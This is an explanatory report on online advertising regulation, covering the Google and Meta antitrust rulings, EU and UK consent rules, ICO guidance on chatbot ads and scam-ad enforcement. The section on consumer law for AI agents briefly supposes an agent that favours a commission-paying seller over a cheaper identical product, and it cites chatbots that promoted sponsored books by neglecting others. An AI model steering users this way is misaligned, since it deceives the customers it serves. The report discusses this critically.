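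Display ad fees are a small part of most product prices. If a shop spends $8 on display ads to sell an $80 tent, a 20% exchange fee accounts for $1.60 of that. Halving the fee would cut the tent's price by 80 cents, or 1%, if the shop received the full saving and passed it all on.

A rough calculation for Google's whole ad-tech business gives a similar result. If Google had collected an extra 10% on all $30 billion of its ad-tech revenue, the overcharge would be $3 billion a year, or less than 40 cents per person worldwide. The true figure could be very different, because that revenue covers several products and not all of it passes through AdX. Even so, Google's fees are unlikely to have raised shop prices much overall.

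News readers may have lost more than shoppers. A news site that sells $90,000 of ads a month would keep $72,000 after a 20% fee and $81,000 after a 10% fee. The extra $9,000 could pay for another journalist or a looser paywall, but the owner could also keep it as profit. Brinkema concluded that Google's conduct had harmed people who read the open web. She inferred this from the harm to publishers and competition, and did not measure how many articles readers had lost or how much more they paid for subscriptions.

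US law gives courts little reason to estimate how much advertising fees raise the prices shoppers pay. Under *Illinois Brick v. Illinois*, a 1977 Supreme Court decision, generally only the direct customers of an illegal monopolist can claim federal antitrust damages. A shopper who paid more because a shop's ads cost more is not Google's direct customer, and so generally cannot claim them.

Private lawsuits could show how much publishers and advertisers lost. In October 2025 a New York judge applied Brinkema's finding to many of their claims, so they did not have to prove the monopoly again (Koenig, 2025, *Google Liable Again As DOJ's Ad Tech Win Extends To MDL*). The rival exchanges Magnite, OpenX and PubMatic have also sued for damages (Digiday, *Everything you need to know about the closing stages*). If experts in these cases estimate what AdX would have charged with more competition, economists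 will have a much better starting point for studying prices and paywalls.

### Google search and AI assistants

In Google's other big US antitrust case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown beside results. Google had paid Apple, phone makers and others to make its search engine the default, spending more than $26 billion in 2021.

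The evidence of harm to advertisers was fairly direct. Mehta found that Google could raise the price of text ads without worrying that advertisers would leave. Harm to users was harder to show, because search is free and Mehta accepted that Google's search engine was the best available. He reasoned that the default deals kept rivals from gaining the users and data they needed to improve, which also reduced the pressure on Google to do better.

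Higher search ad prices are more likely than a display exchange's fee to raise what shoppers pay. Suppose shops pay $1 per click and one click in 20 leads to a sale, so each sale costs $20 in ads. A 10% increase in the price per click adds $2 per sale, and competing shops that advertise on the same searches face the same increase. In a very competitive product market, shops would pass nearly all of the $2 on to buyers. A monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve would pass on half, or $1. Judge Mehta did not measure how much Google's advertisers had passed on.

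In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive deals for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google can still pay for default placement, but in December he limited such deals to one year. Google must also share some search data with qualifying competitors and supply them with search results for a time. The rules last six years.

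These remedies were designed to cover generative AI. Without the ban, Google could have used the same kinds of deals to make Gemini the only AI assistant on many phones. Companies that make AI assistants can also qualify for the shared data, which should help them answer rare or recent queries. But Google does not have to share its advertising data, so a rival could build a better search service and still struggle to earn as much from each search as Google does.

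Critics object that Google can outbid everyone else for the default position every year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth $1.3 trillion more by September 2026 than when Mehta ruled, according to ABC News. Investors plainly did not expect the remedies to hurt the company much, although enthusiasm for AI also raised the share price.

Mehta defended the payments by arguing that a ban would hurt phone and browser makers and, through them, consumers. A phone maker that loses its income from Google might charge more for phones, and a small browser such as Firefox might not survive. He also thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than earlier search engines had been. ChatGPT's popularity supports this view, but Google still dominates search. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

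### Why did Meta win?

The FTC wanted to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. To win, it had to show that Meta still held a monopoly, and that depended on which services counted as competitors. The FTC defined the market as personal social networking, meaning apps that people use mainly to keep up with friends and family. This market included Snapchat and MeWe, a small network, but not TikTok or YouTube.

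Whether the market includes TikTok and YouTube could decide the case. Suppose people spend 60 minutes a day on Meta's apps, 10 on Snapchat, and 50 on TikTok and YouTube combined. Meta's share of that time is 86% if the market includes only its own apps and Snapchat, but 50% if it also includes TikTok and YouTube.

On 18 November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the market and that the FTC had not proved that Meta currently held a monopoly. By then, posts from friends accounted for only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. Most of the rest went to videos and other posts that TikTok and YouTube could also offer. When one of these services shut down temporarily, many of its users turned to the others. The Meta-commissioned experiment that paid people to spend less time on Facebook provided further evidence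 of switching.

The FTC argued that Meta had harmed users with more ads, weaker privacy and less content from friends. Judge Boasberg did not accept this as direct proof of monopoly power. His ruling therefore leaves consumer harm unproven, but it does not show that users are indifferent to ads or that Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp did them no harm at the time.

The best criticism of Boasberg's ruling is that people can use TikTok for entertainment and still have no substitute for Facebook when they want to reach old friends. But a platform that loses entertainment time also loses ad revenue, so it has a reason to improve even if users can't easily reach their friends elsewhere. This argument supports using his wider market to judge ad load, but it is less convincing for features that only friends and family use.

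The case was also about users rather than advertisers. The evidence from Apple's tracking limits suggested that advertisers can lack good substitutes for Meta even when users have several. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

The ad-tech ruling was the US agencies' third defeat in three attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Their cases against Amazon and Apple were still to come. The Google cases show that the agencies can win on the law but lose on remedies, which gives them good reason to prepare a practical plan for a sale much earlier.

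### Who controls publishers' content in AI answers?

In the US search case, the government also asked Judge Mehta to make Google let publishers keep their content out of its AI products while staying in its search results. He refused. European and British authorities have since taken up the issue.

In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google uses publishers' articles in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying the publishers fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos to train AI, and rules that stop competing AI companies from doing the same. Opening an investigation does not mean Google has broken the law, and the Commission has no legal deadline for finishing one.

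The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set rules for a company with lasting market power without first proving a violation. It gained this power over Google in October 2025, when it gave the company "strategic market status" in search. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the separate Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review. The CMA used these powers for its June 2026 order on opt-outs, which came much sooner than a remedy normally would in a traditional competition case.

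Google's best defence is that people like quick answers, and that these could get worse if many reliable news sites opt out, because summaries may then have to depend on weaker sources. Google also argues that it faces strong competition from other AI companies, which do not all have to follow the same rules.

Publishers can reply that a newspaper loses little by blocking a small AI company but cannot easily leave Google Search. The right to refuse could also help publishers with exclusive reporting bargain for payment.

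In these cases, publishers are harmed immediately because they lose visits. The predicted harm to readers is that publishers with less income will eventually produce fewer or worse articles. The authorities could test this by tracking how much original reporting UK publishers produce before and after the UK's opt-out takes effect, and comparing the change with that at similar publishers elsewhere. Readers may not notice a decline for years, and by then some local newspapers could have closed.

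## What do privacy and consumer rules require of targeted and chatbot ads?

The competition cases against Google and Meta mostly concerned how a platform gained or used market power. Privacy and consumer law deals more directly with the person who sees an ad. Some rules require companies to get that person's consent before tracking them. Others restrict tracking outright, require companies to make clear what is an ad, or forbid them to mislead buyers. A company can follow one rule and break another, for example by showing a clearly labelled scam ad to someone who agreed to tracking.

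### Meta's consent-or-pay choice

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), recognises consent only if people give it freely, know what they are agreeing to and can withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to get this kind of consent before using off-site data for advertising. Gatekeepers must also offer a less personalised but otherwise equivalent service to anyone who refuses consent, as BEUC's *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) explains. BEUC represents consumer organisations from more than 30 European countries and has filed complaints against Meta.

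In November 2023 Meta made Facebook and Instagram users in the EU choose between letting it use all their data for ads and paying a monthly subscription to see no ads. It offered no free version with less tracking. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million because this did not give users a genuine choice over their data (Euronews, 2026). The decision covered only March 2024, when the Digital Markets Act's duties became binding, to November 2024, when Meta added a version with less personalised ads (SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*).

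The fine works out to €25 million a month over those eight months, or about 0.2% of Meta's average monthly worldwide revenue in 2024. Meta still profited from breaking the rule if the unlawful choice earned it more than that. A second decision could bring a much larger fine, because the DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and up to 20% for repeat offenders.

Meta changed its screens in June 2025 and again in January 2026, under threat of further penalties. According to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), the January version lets users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited personalisation.

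BEUC found one clear improvement, which is that Meta no longer tells people they are "all set" before they reach the choice about personalisation. But the first screen still offers only ads or a paid subscription, and the option of less personalised ads comes later. Meta also carries over people's earlier settings, although most of those people probably never saw the earlier choice. People who pick less personalised ads get ad breaks that interrupt their browsing.

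BEUC has a good case against the ad breaks, because using less data doesn't require Meta to interrupt anyone. The breaks make commercial sense. In the earlier auction, a thousand views earned the platform $20 with data and $8 without, and a platform could recover some of the difference by making people stop for ads. But the breaks take up the time of users who choose more privacy, and the DMA requires an equivalent service. BEUC's objection to the sentence "Your ads will be less related to your interests" is weaker, since the sentence is accurate.

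The Commission planned to gather evidence on how many people choose each option. When Apple asked iPhone owners directly about tracking, about 80–85% refused. If far fewer refuse on Meta's screens, the design or the ad breaks may be steering them, though Apple's and Meta's questions are not identical. Meta could test for steering by randomly varying the order of the options. BEUC says Meta has supplied no proof that it tested the screens for neutrality.

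Apple's limit on tracking hurt Meta but left Google with data from its many services. The DMA's rule could affect competition differently because only gatekeepers have to follow it. If many people refuse consent, Meta loses part of its advantage over smaller rivals. Small advertisers would probably be harmed too, as they were when Wernerfelt and colleagues withheld off-site data from Meta's ad system.

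### Ads without tracking in the UK

UK law requires companies to get consent before they store or read information, usually cookies, on someone's device for advertising. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this rule for cookies that measure how people use a website, but not for advertising cookies. It also raised the maximum fine 35-fold, according to *Data (Use and Access) Act* (Rijo, 2026).

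The ICO (2026) advised the government in May to let publishers show some ads to people who have not consented. To choose these ads, publishers could use device and browser type, city or region, time of day and the page's broad category, such as "cycling". Ads based on age, gender, interests or tracking across websites would still need consent (Lewis Silkin's *ICO advises government on consent free route for low risk online advertising* (2026)). The ICO accepts that this "wouldn't revolutionise the online advertising ecosystem".

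The change could still give publishers less reason to push for consent. Suppose a news site earns $20 per thousand views from readers who accept tracking and cannot show ads to the rest. If it could earn $8 per thousand views by showing contextual ads to readers who refuse, persuading a reader to accept tracking would add $12 per thousand views instead of $20, so the site would gain less from repeated consent pop-ups.

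### When a prompt reveals something sensitive

Chatbots make it harder to separate contextual ads from personalised ones. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for low-sugar recipes and, a few days later, for shoes that suit swollen feet. A shoe ad beside the second answer is contextual. But the system could also infer from the two questions, perhaps wrongly, that the user has diabetes, store that guess and show a personalised ad for a glucose monitor the following week.

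UK law gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes information about health. The ICO's November 2026 report on LLMs in advertising concludes that LLMs create no new legal requirements but can change how companies have to apply existing ones. Companies need to know what information enters an ad system and which inferences the system uses to select ads, including whether any of these involve special category data. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about health, but a filter that catches a question about insulin could miss questions about recipes and shoes that also suggest the user has diabetes.

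A company also remains responsible when an AI agent runs its campaign, and it needs more evidence from its suppliers than a label or a contractual promise. This matters most when someone withdraws consent. If a chatbot company has already passed the diabetes guess to three advertising firms, deleting its own copy doesn't stop them from using theirs. The ICO says automation should help companies pass such choices along the whole supply chain.

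On fairness, the ICO says people need to recognise an ad and understand how their prompt, earlier chats or inferred interests may have affected it. The word "Sponsored" meets only the first requirement, while a line saying the user is seeing the ad because they asked about shoes last week would meet both. Neither would necessarily change what people buy, since labels barely reduced the persuasive chatbot's effect in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. An explanation could still help users correct a wrong guess about their interests or turn personalisation off.

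The same technology could reduce how much data is shared. A chatbot that picks an ad from the current conversation might not need outside data brokers and could send the advertiser only totals. The ICO warns that such benefits are not automatic. Jazlan and Vekaria found outside trackers on most chatbots, which supports the warning.

### Consumer law for AI agents

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026. The CMA (2026) said the same day that consumer law applies to AI agents as it does to any other product, repeating its guidance from earlier in the year. A supplier must present the agent in a way that matches how it works, explain its risks and limits, and let customers control what it can access and do without asking. The terms must be fair and must not contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

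Meta changed its terms for Muse after several weeks of pre-launch talks with the CMA. Those talks were still going on, and the CMA said it would watch how Muse worked in practice. It advised customers to check an agent's permissions regularly and suggested that some might want to start slowly.

These principles could apply to paid recommendations too. Suppose a company promises that its agent finds the cheapest coffee, but the agent buys a $12 bag from a seller that pays commission, even though an identical bag costs $9 elsewhere. The company would have broken its promise even if everything the agent said about the $12 bag were true. The duty not to omit key information could also cover chatbots like those in the book experiment, which promoted sponsored books mainly by neglecting the others.

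Proving it would be difficult. The CMA and other UK regulators have set up a form for people to report their experiences with agents, but customers cannot report a cheaper product they never saw. Regulators would probably have to make test purchases with many accounts and compare the agent's choices with the offers available at the time.

### Scam ads and "free" services

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act (DSA) by letting scam ads reach millions of people. Meta could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Stanciuc, 2026). Based on Meta's 2024 revenue, that would be almost $10 billion. The Commission has not yet made a final decision.

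The earlier example of two tent shops shows why a platform might need a strong incentive to remove scams. Shop A bids $30 per thousand views and shop B bids $20, so A wins and pays $20. Then a scammer joins the auction, charging $80 for a tent, as A does, but never sending one. Because the scammer has no tent to buy, it can bid almost $80, so it wins and pays A's bid of $30. The platform earns $10 more per thousand views, at least until cheated buyers start to leave or distrust its ads. A large enough fine would remove that gain.

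EU consumer law may also change how platforms describe their services. Meta offers its services "free of charge" with ads, which BEUC considers misleading because users provide their data in exchange. In September 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's top court whether calling such a service free misleads consumers. Most Facebook users presumably know that ads fund it, but they are less likely to know how much data Meta receives from other companies. A ruling that required Meta to explain this would therefore be more useful than one that only removed the word "free".

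### A limit on tracking children

In the US, the FTC required YouTube to stop behavioural tracking on content made for children. According to a review by Moradi and colleagues, Johnson and co-authors found that the affected channels then posted fewer videos. Among channels that had made videos for both children and general audiences, 42% stopped making children's videos. After Google set a similar rule for children's games on Android, developers updated the games less often and more of the games disappeared from the store.

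Moradi and colleagues reply that children's apps are full of low-quality advertising, and that having fewer apps might be an improvement. That is possible, but we can't tell from a count of videos or games whether the good or the bad ones disappeared. A parent who values one carefully made science channel could lose it along with a hundred channels of toy advertisements.

The FTC's other recent measures on advertising and pricing deal more with deception. They include its ban on fake reviews and its proposal to make sellers disclose personalised prices.

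### The Commission's verdict on its own rules

The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026), published in October, concludes that online advertising harms advertisers, publishers and citizens, and that AI could make this worse. It finds that transparency has improved only piecemeal since the DMA, and that advertisers still cannot tell well enough where their money goes, even when they want to avoid funding fraud or disinformation. It also remains unclear under the DSA whether large platforms' measures against harmful advertising are effective.

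*Bei Online-Werbung versagt die europäische Tech-Regulierung* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that the 570-page study, by the consultancy AWO, traces most of the harms to the market's dependence on personal data. Data collected for ads also ends up with data brokers, and journalists showed in 2025 that it could be used to spy on senior EU staff. According to one estimate in the study, fraud, such as fake clicks by bots, may have taken a quarter of the EU's €63 billion online ad spending in 2025, or about €16 billion.

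Fake clicks do not harm shoppers directly, but they make it more expensive for shops to reach real shoppers. If a quarter of the clicks on its ads come from bots, a shop that pays $1 per click pays about $1.33 per human click.

The study recommends many new measures. On 10 November 2026, Dachwitz reported that a leaked draft of the Digital Fairness Act, a proposal to fill gaps in consumer law, appeared to include none of them. The Commission planned to present the proposal the next day.

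### Have privacy rules harmed free services?

The advertising industry argues that limits on tracking cut publishers' income and so reduce the supply of free websites and apps. Moradi and colleagues disagree, concluding that recent privacy rules "have not meaningfully harmed" free services. Their review describes four estimates of how much less publishers earn from ads without tracking:

| What the researchers compared | Difference in publishers' ad revenue without tracking |
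|---|---|
| People who opted out of targeted ads and people who did not | −52% |
| Random Google users with and without cookies | −52% on average |
| 42 million ad views at 100 publishers, adjusted for differences between users, advertisers and publishers | −24% |
| Ad sales at one large media company | about −4% |

Google's test used random assignment, but it counted only payments made through Google's own system. A publisher that was offered less there could have sold the ad space elsewhere.

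All four comparisons can also overstate what publishers would lose if nobody could be tracked. Suppose advertisers have $100 to spend on two equally large groups of readers, and only one group can be tracked. If they pay 52% less for the untracked group, they spend about $68 on the tracked group and $32 on the other. If neither group could be tracked and advertisers kept the same budget, they would spend $50 on each, and publishers' total income would not change. Advertisers might instead move some of the money to search ads or television, so publishers could still lose income, but the 52% gap doesn't show how much.

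Some apparent losses under the GDPR may be gaps in the data. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver studied 1,084 online firms after the law took effect in 2018 and found that recorded page views fell by 11.1% and recorded revenue by 13.3%. If some visitors refuse tracking, a site's software could record fewer visits even though nobody has left. The researchers said they could not separate this effect from real economic harm.

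The evidence on apps is stronger. Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store left after the GDPR, and that the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%. Moradi and colleagues point out that many of the departing apps had few users and no recent updates, so their exit probably did little harm, but this doesn't explain the fall in new apps. The number of new apps that became successful fell at a similar rate, so users probably missed out on some they would have liked.

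Other studies found little lasting damage. Lefrere and colleagues compared news and media websites in the EU and the US and found no significant effect of the GDPR on how much new content EU sites produced or how much people engaged with it on social media. The number of apps in Apple's store fell after the company limited tracking in 2021, then recovered to above its earlier level. Few developers started charging for their apps, since the share of paid apps rose by only 0.071%. These results support the review's conclusion for news sites and iPhone apps, but it seems too strong for Android apps after the GDPR and for children's videos.

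As with the research on ad blockers and advertised products, the review shares authors with some of the studies it cites here, including the one on Apple's app store. Its position therefore has fewer independent studies behind it than it lists.

### Which sellers lost?

When France's competition authority fined Apple, it cited a revenue loss of 39.4% among the firms most dependent on Meta's ads. In their review, Moradi and colleagues rightly ask how many firms this figure covers, and whether they offered good products at fair prices. If tracking had mainly helped sellers of overpriced or shoddy goods, buyers would gain from those sellers' losses. Nobody has measured whether tracking did so, but researchers could start with the sellers' prices, returns and complaints from before 2021.

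Even honest sellers may get less from targeted ads than they pay. In a randomised experiment by Frick, Belo and Telang, an ad platform contributed 4.35% of the profit from sales but charged the seller 8.12% of that profit. If a rule made those ads less effective, the seller might stop buying them and end up better off. But sellers that rely on ads to find their first customers could lose much more from such a rule.

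Apple's limit on tracking has probably given consumers some protection from fraud. Bian and co-authors found that fraud complaints fell after the change, and fell more in areas where more people had iPhones, as one would expect if the change caused the drop.

Consent rules also seem to work better when regulators enforce them. Early consent pop-ups often made it easy to accept tracking and hard to refuse. A study of more than 900 news websites in the EU and the US, cited by Moradi and colleagues, found that after governments intervened, fewer sites used pop-ups that nudged people to accept.
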